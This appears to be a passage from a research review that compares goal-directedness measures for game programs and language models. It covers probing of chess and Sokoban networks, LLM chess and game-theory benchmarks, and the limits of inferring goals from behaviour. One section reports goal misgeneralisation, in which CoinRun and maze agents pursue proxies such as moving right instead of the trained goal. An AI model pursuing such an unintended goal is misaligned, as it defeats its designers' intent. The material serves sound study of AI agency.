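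Cruz (2025) examined moves further ahead in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of the winning line, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy at the seventh was low. He also found positions where the network looks ahead along two lines of play. When he altered the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other.

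These results come from difficult puzzles chosen to make look-ahead likely, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. A network can also look ahead and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) turned each layer's activations into a choice of move, as if that layer were the last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was still present in these puzzles, and a probe could read the future move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved.

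Most of these winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that its late layers increasingly favour safe positions. When they pushed the activations the other way, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. A bias towards safety that helps in ordinary games had overridden a winning plan, which resembles GPT-OSS-20B's drift towards useless keys. An analyst who scored only the decoded plan would overestimate how strongly the network pursues the win.

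### Comparing the two bodies of evidence

Both sets of studies train small classifiers on activations and find information about future moves. They differ in most other respects:

| | GPT-OSS-20B in grids | Sokoban network | Leela without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for future moves | Small transformer | Linear, 160 parameters | Two learned matrices that score pairs of squares |
| Best result | Next move 66.5%; five in a row 7.3% | Over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead | Player's following move 92% |
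| Effect of a narrow intervention | None in 456 runs | Up to 98.8% of attempts succeed | Large drop in preference for the correct move |

The horizons are hard to compare directly. The language-model probe had to get a whole sequence right, while the Sokoban probe was scored on each box move separately. If a probe predicted each move correctly about 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would get five in a row about 59% of the time, so the Sokoban network still looks much easier to decode. A move or step also represents different amounts of progress in different games, since looking two moves ahead may be enough to solve a chess puzzle, while 50 steps of Sokoban can be mostly walking.

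The probes also read from different positions. In the Sokoban and chess networks, researchers read information about each square from the place where the network stores that square. Arghal and colleagues read the language model at a few tokens after the end of the grid, where it would have to fit the whole map into a few lists of numbers. This choice may account for some of the blur in their maps. The evidence also covers only one language model, at a low reasoning setting. The weaker results for GPT-OSS-20B therefore don't show that language models plan less than game networks do.

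The largest gap between the evidence for game networks and for language models is in causal tests. Researchers have redirected the Sokoban agent along a route they chose and disrupted a chess network's look-ahead at particular squares. The comparable test for a language model would be to change only the decoded goal position or plan and check whether the model heads for the new place.

The Sokoban network has no separate search like AlphaZero's, and the chess studies removed the search from their network. A player that searches keeps its explicit plan in a tree outside the network, where researchers can read the moves it considered and the values it gave them without a probe. The language model's closest equivalent is its reasoning text, which is also readable and outside the activations but may not state everything that shaped the choice.

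Adding search can change the player's choice. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full Leela engine on the puzzles its network had failed, and with enough search it found the winning moves. A preference for safety found in the network's activations would therefore be a poor guide to what the full player does. Likewise, a good move by the full player doesn't show that its network had planned it.

### Scoring hidden states with MEG

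None of these studies produces a goal-directedness score. Xu and Rivera's classifier computes a number from a language model's activations, but that number estimates how the model was trained, not which goal the model represents. MacDermott and colleagues propose applying MEG to a network's activations, which would link them more directly to a formal measure of goal-directedness. The two-square task shows what this could add.

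Suppose one language model always moves to the side where it believes the goal is, but its belief is wrong in 20% of rounds. Another always believes correctly but moves to the opposite side in 20% of rounds. Both score 0.19 nats when the utility is the pay-off. If the utility is instead 1 when the final square matches the side that the model's hidden state represents, the first model scores 0.69 nats, because it always acts on its belief, and the second still scores 0.19.

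The utility has to combine the hidden state with a result of the move, such as the final square. The model forms the hidden state before it moves, so the move cannot affect it, and a utility based on the hidden state alone would give a score of zero.

Errors in the probe would lower the score. If the probe misreads the represented side in 10% of rounds at random, the model with the wrong beliefs scores 0.37 nats instead of 0.69, and the other model scores 0.12. On maps as blurred as those from GPT-OSS-20B, a low score could be due to errors in the probe as much as to the model.

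The choice of when to read the activations matters even more. Once a network has chosen its move, its activations contain that move, and a utility function can reward doing what they indicate. A player that tosses a coin and stores the result would then score 0.69. For GPT-OSS-20B, this is a reason to use activations from before the reasoning, although a model may correct its picture of the grid while it reasons. The problem is harder to avoid in the Sokoban network, because its memory holds a plan at almost every moment. The values in a search player's tree, its nearest equivalent to a hidden state, have the same problem.

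## Game programs and language models scored in the same games

No one appears to have published a goal-directedness score for both a game program and a prompted language model in the same game, whether by MEG, causal discovery, the agent-or-device test or GD. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on people, engines and language models, sorts evaluations into ten kinds, which include legality, move quality, playing strength and calibration but not goal-directedness. The grid study by Arghal and colleagues used a search algorithm to supply the correct moves but did not score the algorithm itself.

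The closest studies either grade how well both game programs and language models play or fit a rationality parameter like β to language models alone.

### The same chess positions, graded by Stockfish

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker gave the same 1,500 positions to Leela Chess Zero, several language models and a player that picks legal moves at random. A third of the positions were openings that occur in at least 1,000 master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves for each side. For the rest, which we can call scattered positions, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

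Stockfish evaluated the position before and after each move. The difference between the two evaluations is the move's centipawn loss, and 100 centipawns is about the value of a pawn. The maximum loss is 1,000, which is also the loss for an illegal move. The table shows the average losses. Some of the figures for Leela and GPT-5 are calculated from the averages and percentages that the study reports.

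| Player | Openings | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, two seconds per move | 4 | 18 | 54 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, least reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |

All the players faced the same positions, but they did not have the same actions available. Leela can only choose legal moves, whereas the language models received no list of them. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 lost more than the random player on everything except openings, largely because GPT-5 made illegal moves and the random player never did. Counting only legal moves, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per move in openings, about a quarter of the random player's loss, but it still did no better than the random player in scattered positions.

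The players' computing budgets also differed. Leela had two seconds per move on a laptop, while GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used an average of 3,426 tokens on an opening and 16,953 on a scattered position, and these amounts have no common unit. The operator chose GPT-5's reasoning setting, much as the operator of a search program chooses the number of simulations. Raising this setting cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%, so much of its loss at the lowest setting came from limited reasoning rather than a lack of ability.

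The goals also differed. Leela learned to win games, while the prompt told the language models that their score depended on both the quality of the move and the format of the answer. In 201 of its 1,500 answers, 200 of them on scattered positions, Claude Opus began with free-text reasoning instead of the requested format and reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Pleiss and colleagues counted a cut-off answer without a legal move as an illegal move, because the model had ignored the instructions. Excluding the cut-off answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves in scattered positions from 72.0% to 54.3%. The model may have been trying harder to find a good move at the expense of the format, in which case its pursuit of one goal was scored as a failure at the other.

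### Illegal moves and the presentation of the position

Many of the illegal moves came in positions where the side to move was in check. These made up 54% of the scattered positions but produced between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves there. When in check, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move 21.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 99.3% of the time. In the other scattered positions, the models' rates ranged from 0.9% to 87.8%. A model that overlooks a check has misread the board or misapplied a rule, which is weak ability. GPT-5 also used the most tokens on the positions it played worst. Long reasoning does not prove effort, but one would not expect this pattern from a model that had stopped trying.

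The rate of illegal moves also depends on the notation. Each model wrote its move twice in the same answer, once in standard notation (such as Nf3) and once as a start and end square (g1f3). Using the second version instead of the first lowers GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves from 41% to 37% and raises GPT-3.5's from 75% to 80%. The ranking of the three kinds of position stays the same. Pleiss and colleagues gave all the models the board as one compact line of text and did not test other ways of presenting it.

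*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) varied how the game was presented in a tournament with 13 language models, a random player and Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur. Most models did best when they saw the current board and could reason before moving. Nearly all of them played poorly when the rules forbade any reasoning. In "blindfold" games, where the model sees only the list of moves so far, a few models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, still played competently.

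Liu and colleagues gave most models a list of legal moves, because those models could not play effectively without one. The list brings their options close to Maia's. But several models still named illegal moves more than 5% of the time, and some forfeited so often that they were rated below the random player. *Disentangling generalization and memorization* has no condition with such a list and recommends adding one to separate finding a legal move from choosing a good one.

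### What the engine's grade measures

Centipawn loss measures regret using Stockfish's evaluations, so it has the same circularity as any engine-based utility. In the Ruy López opening, Leela and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both chose a long-established reply and lost 13 centipawns, while the random player happened to pick the move Stockfish rated highest and lost nothing.

The same centipawn loss can also affect the chance of winning by different amounts. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, points out that giving up 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a loss in a level position but does not change the likely result in an overwhelmingly won one. If the chance of winning with an advantage of x pawns is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.37x)), dropping a pawn lowers it from 50% to 41% in a level position, but only from about 98% to 97% for a player ten pawns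 ahead.

The commentary study therefore converts evaluations into winning chances. It also leaves out 60 of its 325 positions, in which the played move lowered the winning chances by 10 to 20 percentage points, because human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves, sometimes for sound practical reasons. Pleiss and colleagues kept centipawns because winning chances barely differ between good and bad moves once a position is decided. That is sensible for measuring skill, but a measure of goal-directedness toward winning should give little weight to the choice of move in a decided position, and scattered positions are often lopsided from the start.

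Two of the studies compare the models with random choice, which brings them closer to the formal measures. Pleiss and colleagues divide a player's loss by the random player's loss on the same kind of position. One minus this ratio is the GD formula with perfect play as the standard, so it only rescales performance. In openings, this value is about 0.75 for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, counting only legal moves, and about 0.96 for Leela. Everitt and colleagues report that GD and regret give different results for their language models, so one can't substitute for the other.

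Liu and colleagues score a move by taking Stockfish's estimate of its winning chances, subtracting the average estimate for all legal moves, and dividing by that average. A random player scores 0 on average, and an illegal move scores −1. The highest possible score depends on the position. It is 0.11 if the average move wins 90% of the time and the best move always wins, but 2 if the average move wins 20% of the time and the best move wins 60%. Bad positions with one saving move therefore dominate a player's average score.

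An analyst could approximate MEG more closely using the positions and answers published by Pleiss and colleagues. Stockfish would have to evaluate every legal move, about 38,600 in total, and the analyst could then fit β separately for Leela and each language model. The scores would have the same weaknesses as any engine-based utility.

### Ratings from whole games

Ratings based on game results do not depend on an engine's evaluation of single moves. In 2025, none of the models that Liu and colleagues tested could beat Maia-1100, which is rated about 1,600 on the chess site Lichess. Some language models now rate higher. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports tests in which each model played 32 games against eight engines and was rated on the Lichess scale. Two general-purpose models, listed as Gemini and Sol, reached about 2,200 and 2,070. The strongest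 language model, the researchers' own Queen, rated below Leela.

A rating puts both kinds of system on a single scale, and winning is the goal for both. But players do not face the same positions, because each player's moves change the course of the game. Thirty-two games are also too few to separate players of similar strength. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that two players would need to play each other at least 356 times to establish a 50-point gap from their win rate alone.

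Low ratings have several possible causes. *LLM CHESS* (2025) lists models that won none of their 30 games and never finished one, because they failed to follow instructions. Their results are almost no evidence of how well they would choose among legal moves. Computing budgets can also be very unequal. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo used about six tokens per move, while o4-mini used nearly 5,700 at its high reasoning setting.

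Forfeits also affect opponents' ratings. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, the parser replaced some models' empty answers with fixed moves, and wins over those models raised the other models' ratings by 43 to 176 points. A model that often forfeits in a chess tournament could inflate its opponents' ratings in the same way.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) scores both whole games and individual moves. It grades moves with a perfect solver for Connect Four and Stockfish for chess, and records how often a player chooses the top-ranked move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 played chess well compared with the other language models, but chose the top-ranked move less often than Stockfish set to a basic level. This comparison favours Stockfish, because the weakened version evaluates positions in much the same way as the version that grades it. The language models also made more illegal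 moves in Connect Four and chess than in tic-tac-toe.

### Games that a program can solve

Small games can be solved exactly, so the grader's accuracy is not in doubt. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* grades moves in tic-tac-toe and Nim against minimax, an algorithm that works out the result of perfect play. A move counts as optimal if minimax could have chosen it. The score leaves out positions where every legal move is optimal, because good and bad players do equally well there. This solves part of the problem that tied moves cause for MEG.

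The language models' opponents include a Monte-Carlo tree search program with 1,000 simulations, which plays well but sometimes errs. A researcher could grade the program's moves by the rule used for the language models and compare both on one scale, with the same legal moves and the same goal of winning. The study's Nim game starts with rows of one, three, five and seven objects, so it has at most 384 arrangements, few enough to compute MEG exactly.

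The choice of opponent matters here, as it does for MEG in chess. From that starting position the first player loses against perfect play, so its moves can count towards its goal-directedness score only against an opponent that makes mistakes.

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that a language agent's regret in the same two games fell after the agent trained by playing against itself. This suggests the earlier regret came at least partly from a lack of skill, but training can also make a model more inclined to try to win.

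### Rationality parameters fitted to language models

The λ of quantal response equilibrium is the closest published counterpart to MEG's β. MacDermott and colleagues use β only to compute their score, whereas studies of λ report its fitted value.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun obtained usable λ values for five models in their bluffing game, in which a player holds a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ, at 1.11, and bluffed least. Claude Haiku had the lowest λ, at 0.53.

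The study did not fit λ to a game program, but it did solve the game exactly. In the solution, a player holding 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player holding 2 claims 3 or 4, and a player holding 3 or more tells the truth. By a rough calculation that ignores claims below the true number, a program that followed this solution perfectly would get a λ of about 0.9 to 1.2, depending on how often the formula assumes that the opponent will challenge. GPT-4o-mini has about the same λ, but this doesn't mean that the two systems are equally rational. The perfect player looks erratic because the formula for λ uses mismatched pay-offs, under which a player holding 2 would do better to claim 6.

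A second game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows how a low λ can mislead. In each round two players choose whether to cooperate, and each earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does. The fitted λ was zero for all six models with usable data, which would normally mean random choice, but the models cooperated in 89% to 95% of rounds. They consistently chose the option with the lower pay-off in the formula, and the fit did not allow the negative λ needed to describe this. MEG does allow negative values, and a player that cooperates 90% of the time would score about 0.37 nats per choice if the gap between the two pay-offs stayed constant. Mutual cooperation also earns both players a high total over many rounds, and the models did not know when the game would end. The zero probably reflects a poor choice of utility function and is not evidence of weak ability or weak pursuit.

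Empty answers distorted these results as well. The first release gave Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10 in the prisoner's dilemma because the parser had recorded empty answers as defections in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. In an auction game, the parser replaced unusable bids with the equilibrium bid, so a model that failed to answer appeared to bid perfectly. The parser replaced 88.8% of Kimi K2's bids this way.

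Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, try to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the game. They tested 22 language models on 13 one-shot games, with 30 runs of each game. Their formula assumes that players reason to different depths, where a player at level k responds to players at lower levels and has a rationality parameter

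λ_k = γ · k.

The number γ represents the influence of the game, and τ, the average depth, represents the model's ability. The separation is imperfect, because a model's τ can vary widely between games. OpenAI's o1 had a τ of 4.74 in one competitive game and 0.14 in a game that mixes cooperation and competition. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its τ from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game and lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in a cooperative one.

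A model that cares about the other player's pay-off, or expects the other player to be generous, could get a low τ however well it reasons. Like λ, τ depends on the assumption that each model wants only its own pay-off. Jia and colleagues compare the models with human participants in one game, where 17 model settings scored above the humans, but they do not score a game program.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) also fits rationality parameters to language models and a group of people. For the GPT-OSS model, six of the games had more than one equilibrium at the fitted value. In those games, the parameter gives several predictions of how the model will play, and the analyst has to choose one.

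### Poker and exploitability

In poker, the usual benchmark for a program is its exploitability, which is how much an ideal opponent who knew its strategy could win from it. The strongest programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the choices that would have done better. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, this brings exploitability towards zero.

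No published study seems to report exploitability scores for both a poker program and a prompted language model. *PokerSkill* (2026) notes that even language models with extra poker training did worse than solvers on an earlier poker benchmark. *SpinGPT* (2025) reports that leading models could not play competently from a prompt alone, and attributes this to the small number of high-quality poker hands in their training text. *PokerSkill* gives language models detailed written rules for poker decisions and reports competitive play in two-player no-limit hold'em without further training or a solver. If the earlier failures were caused by a lack of poker knowledge, the low scores showed weak ability.

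A language model's exploitability is hard to compute in full poker because the ideal opponent needs the model's action probabilities in every situation, including rare ones. It would be much easier to compute in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, where challenging a claim gains 4 points if it is a bluff and loses 2 if it is true. If a fraction p of such claims are bluffs, a challenge gains 6p − 2 points on average. For example, if half of a model's claims of 6 were bluffs, an opponent could gain an average of 1 point by challenging each one. The exact solution makes p equal to 1/3 for every claim that might be a bluff, so challenging these claims gains nothing on average.

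Pechon-Elkins and Chun report an exploitability of zero for the exact solution and about 1.05 points per round for a strategy they had wrongly proposed in their first release. They do not appear to report exploitability for the language models, although they could estimate each model's strategy from its recorded games. High exploitability would not necessarily show that a model was only weakly pursuing a win. A player who notices that an opponent never challenges should bluff constantly, which wins more against that opponent but makes the player easy to exploit.

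## Why the scores are not yet like-for-like

Even if a game program and a language model played the same game under the same rules, their scores could differ because of the analyst's choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a reference frame. The frame specifies the system's boundary, which variables could be the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. MEG, GD and the other measures all depend on such choices, and researchers have no standard set of choices that suits both game programs and language models.

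### Where each system ends

Abel and colleagues repeat an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in someone's hand may count as part of that person or part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The same question arises inside a program, and they cite work by Nan Jiang on a learning algorithm that uses a neural network. One could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers, and even the optimal policy can depend on that choice.

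An analyst could count these parts in or out:

| Role | Search-based game program | Prompted language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learned part | Policy and value network | Model weights |
| Deliberation | Tree search and its simulation budget | Reasoning text and its token limit |
| Knowledge of the rules | Simulator | Prompt |
| Choice of the final move | Rule for using visit counts | Temperature, parser and fallback moves |
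| Outside help | Opening books, endgame tables | Tools, such as a chess engine |
| Origin | Self-play training | Pre-training and later training |

The two entries in each row serve similar purposes but are not equivalent. For instance, a simulator applies the rules exactly, while a prompt only describes them.

The choice of which parts of each system to score can reverse a comparison. Suppose that in the two-square task the search player's network alone reaches the goal only 80% of the time, and that the search corrects all its mistakes. Suppose also that the language model can be given a solver that always names the right square, and that it follows the solver's answer.

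| What the analyst scores | Reaches the goal | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Network with search | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Language model alone | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Language model with solver | 1.00 | 0.69 |

In the usual comparison, a full game program leads a language model without tools by 0.5 nats. The two tie when both have their aids or when neither does.

A model that copies the solver's answer still scores 0.69 if the analyst puts the solver outside the boundary, rather than removing it, and treats its answer as something the model observes. GD, however, depends on the boundary even when the behaviour stays the same. Suppose the language model never calls the solver and reaches the goal 80% of the time, the best it can do unaided. Its GD is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1 if the solver does not count among its capabilities, and (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 if it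 does. The operator of a search program creates the same ambiguity by choosing the program's simulation budget.

Including the training process matters most for Kenton and colleagues' test, because a frozen network usually fails on its own but passes when assessed together with its training. A reasonable convention would be to score each system both as people use it and without outside help, and to publish both results.

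### Many goals for one behaviour

Researchers who agree on the boundary may still disagree about the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit an agent's behaviour equally well, even when the observer has unlimited data.

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every policy is then optimal. MEG deals with this case, since all policies achieve the same utility and the score is zero. Other cases are harder to exclude. *Potential shaping* gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a to

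R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Suppose that Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, and leave discounting aside. The player then gains 1 for each step towards the goal and loses 1 for each step away. Over any complete route to the goal, these gains and losses add up to the starting distance, however many detours the route contains. A player who wants only to arrive and a player who enjoys every step closer therefore prefer the same routes.

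Another change shifts reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. Suppose a button leads to a red or a blue square with equal probability. One player values each square at 1, and another values red at 2 and blue at 0. Pressing the button is worth 1 to both, so they behave identically. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions produce the same soft-optimal policy at a given β if and only if these two kinds of change can turn one into the other.

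Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is harmless when all the compatible reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. It is harmless for a MEG score in a fixed environment, because reward functions with the same soft-optimal policies get the same score. But it matters for predicting behaviour after the environment changes. If the button is changed to lead to red 90% of the time, it becomes worth 1.8 to the player who likes red and stays worth 1 to the other, so the two may start to act differently.

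### The limits of prediction from behaviour

An observer can be as uncertain about a system's beliefs as about its goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well an observer could predict a system's behaviour in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. Their basic assumptions favour the observer. The system maximises a utility that the observer can see, and it acts on an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the familiar environment. The observer also knows those effects.

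In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients of five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Two of the types have blood pressure at level A. Treatment 0 helps one of these two types, and treatment 1 helps both. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level A.

Nobody has seen how the other three types respond at level A, so the AI could believe anything about them. For the two familiar types, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2, measured as a share of all patients. The other three make up 60% of patients and could favour either treatment by up to 0.6. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1 has an overall advantage of anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the same data but lead to opposite choices:

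| World model | Expected success of treatment 0 | Expected success of treatment 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out either choice from any data. Observing the system in several environments or having information about the new one narrows the range. Weaker assumptions widen it. When the AI's world model only approximately matches the familiar environment, the range in one version of the example grows to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI pursues a substitute for the observed utility and the observer doesn't know how the two are related, the observer again can learn nothing about the AI's choice from the data.

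An analyst can open a search program's simulator and check what it predicts under new rules, although the network's evaluations remain hard to interpret. A language model's world model is spread through its weights, so an analyst who has only its behaviour faces all the uncertainty described above. The same number of recorded moves therefore supports firmer predictions about the search program than about the language model.

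Experiments can help, because the bounds apply to predictions about untested conditions. Arghal and colleagues note that an experimenter who can design the environments could in principle identify a system's goal if the system sees everything, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these requirements.

### Game agents that learned a different goal

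Specifying a reward does not guarantee that a trained system will pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is the classic demonstration. It uses *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the goal it was trained to pursue.

In CoinRun, a platform game, the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels where the coin was placed at random. The network still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the network much better at pursuing it.

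Similar behaviour has appeared in other games. A network trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. Another network learned to open chests with keys in levels that had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. GPT-OSS-20B's detours to useless keys look similar, but the game network's preference comes from a known training set, and nobody has traced where the language model's preference comes from.

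In the two-square task, suppose the goal is always on the right during training and the player always goes right. The player scores 0.69 nats both towards the pay-off and towards ending up on the right. If the goal is then equally likely to appear on either side and the player still goes right, the score towards the pay-off drops to 0, while the other stays at 0.69. An analyst who saw only the training environment couldn't tell whether the player had learned to seek the pay-off or to end up on the right.

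Langosco and colleagues also applied the agent-or-device test to paths they generated in a small grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading reliably to the goal's old position came from an agent, the same as for a path to the correct position. A path that got stuck when the starting position changed scored only 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from losing the ability to navigate, as long as the analyst has included the wrong goal among the possible goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible weights for possible goals and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

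Later work supports the main finding but leaves some doubt about how to describe it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that training with the coin spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere in new levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained network did only 3.63% better than a baseline that moved or jumped right at random, and it may have gained that margin just by learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. A habit of moving right might therefore explain much of the behaviour, and it is debatable whether to call this a goal.

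The boundary also matters for Langosco and colleagues' networks, which have an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how good each position is and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic valued being at the wall.

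CoinRun agents play without search, so only the actor's preference affects their moves. AlphaZero's search uses its network's value estimates, so a similar mismatch could give the network and the full program different goals. The search would correct some of this, but only where it reaches the end of a game. We can safely say what goal the builders of a game program specified, but the network alone may not pursue it.

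### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against an objective measure partly on the basis of Dennett's account, under which several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the analyst's formal model of it, rather than a property of the system alone.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in their examples of a maze without cheese, a stone that cannot move and a black hole, because nothing the system does can change the pay-off. They suggest that a correction for ability like GD's could in theory resolve such problems, because the best possible behaviour would then reflect the agent's limited abilities.

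In all three cases, however, GD is undefined, because the system, the random player and the best possible player all get the same return and the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined result is a reasonable warning that the environment offers no test, but GD does not resolve the cases any better than MEG.

The stone causes more trouble if the analyst gives it the wrong set of actions. Suppose that in the two-square task the options are left, right and staying put, and the stone always stays put. It never gets the pay-off, whereas a random player gets it a third of the time. The measures then give:

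| Case | MEG (nats) | GD |
|---|---|---|
| No cheese | 0 | Undefined |
| Stone with no choice | 0 | Undefined |
| Stone credited with three options | 0.41 | 1 |
| Black hole | 0 | Undefined |

MEG gives the stone a score of log(1/2) − log(1/3) = 0.41, because a player who avoids the pay-off would stay put half the time, which predicts the stone better than a random choice among three options. GD gives it (0 − 1/3) / (0 − 1/3) = 1, because the stone does as well as its abilities allow. Both results are absurd, and both disappear when the analyst lists only actions the stone could take. The same care is necessary when a language model and a game program have different legal options.

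### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that behaviour may fit a broad goal and a narrower one equally well, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by some margin.

MEG can separate a goal from a narrower version of it if the narrower version's extra condition holds only some of the time. Suppose the search player reaches the goal every day of the week, and consider the narrower goal of reaching it on weekdays only. The narrower goal predicts every move on five days and nothing at the weekend, so its score is 5/7 of 0.69, or 0.50 nats. The broader goal scores 0.69 and explains the behaviour better. GD does not separate them, because the player gets the highest possible return under either goal and so has a GD of 1 for both. This makes sense for a measure of how fully a system uses its abilities, but a high GD towards a goal does not show that the system has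 that exact goal.

One of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments is an example of the problem. They trained a network to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line first. Its behaviour in the training mazes could not show whether it was pursuing the colour, the shape or both. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a similar possibility, a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

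Experiments like this one can rule out particular alternatives but not all of them, because nobody can vary every condition that might belong to a goal. A score can still show that the yellow-gem description predicts the network better than the red-line description.

### A second player

Most of the measures assume a system has no strategic rivals. Langosco and colleagues say that systems with several agents don't naturally fit the division into agents and devices.

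If the two mice in Rajcic and Søgaard's example cooperate, both benefit when either finds the cheese. If they compete, even taking turns does not solve the problem. When one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it must work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

The two-square task with a second player shows what happens to the scores. Suppose that the goal pays 1 to a player who reaches it alone and 0.5 to each player if both do. The other square now pays 0.6 to anyone who goes there. If the rival goes to the goal with probability r, going there is worth 1 − 0.5r on average. All players keep their old policies, and a minus sign marks a player who does worse than random:

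| Player scored | Against a coin-tosser | Against the language model | Against the search player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search player | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Language model | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |

Against the coin-tosser, the goal is worth 0.75 and is the better choice. The language model goes to the goal 80% of the time, which makes both squares worth 0.6, so no choice against it can count as evidence of a goal. Against the search player, the goal is worth only 0.5 and is the worse choice. Scores for the same moves therefore range from the maximum to its negative, depending on the opponent. If the two systems played each other, the language model would score −0.19 and the search player 0.

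GD has the same weakness, because both the random player's return and the best attainable return depend on the opponent. GD is undefined against the language model.

Game theory offers ways to include the rival, but they require a lot of computation. One method divides the game into smaller games and finds an equilibrium for each. Another has one player consider many possible models of the other, who may be modelling the first in turn, and so on without end. People rarely reason beyond two or three levels, according to work that Rajcic and Søgaard cite, and an analyst would have to choose how many levels to allow a program or a language model.

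Scoring every system against a fixed panel of opponents would still leave out opponents who adapt, and it would ignore what each system assumes about its opponent. For example, AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, whereas a language model's prompt may identify its opponent.

### Scores relative to a stated model

A common objection to frame-dependence is that it makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes this argument and instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, reserving genuine agency for systems capable of the highest. This test might be useful, but it does not remove the boundary problem. It requires a sensory mechanism that links the environment to the system's internal states, so an analyst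 must already know where the system ends.

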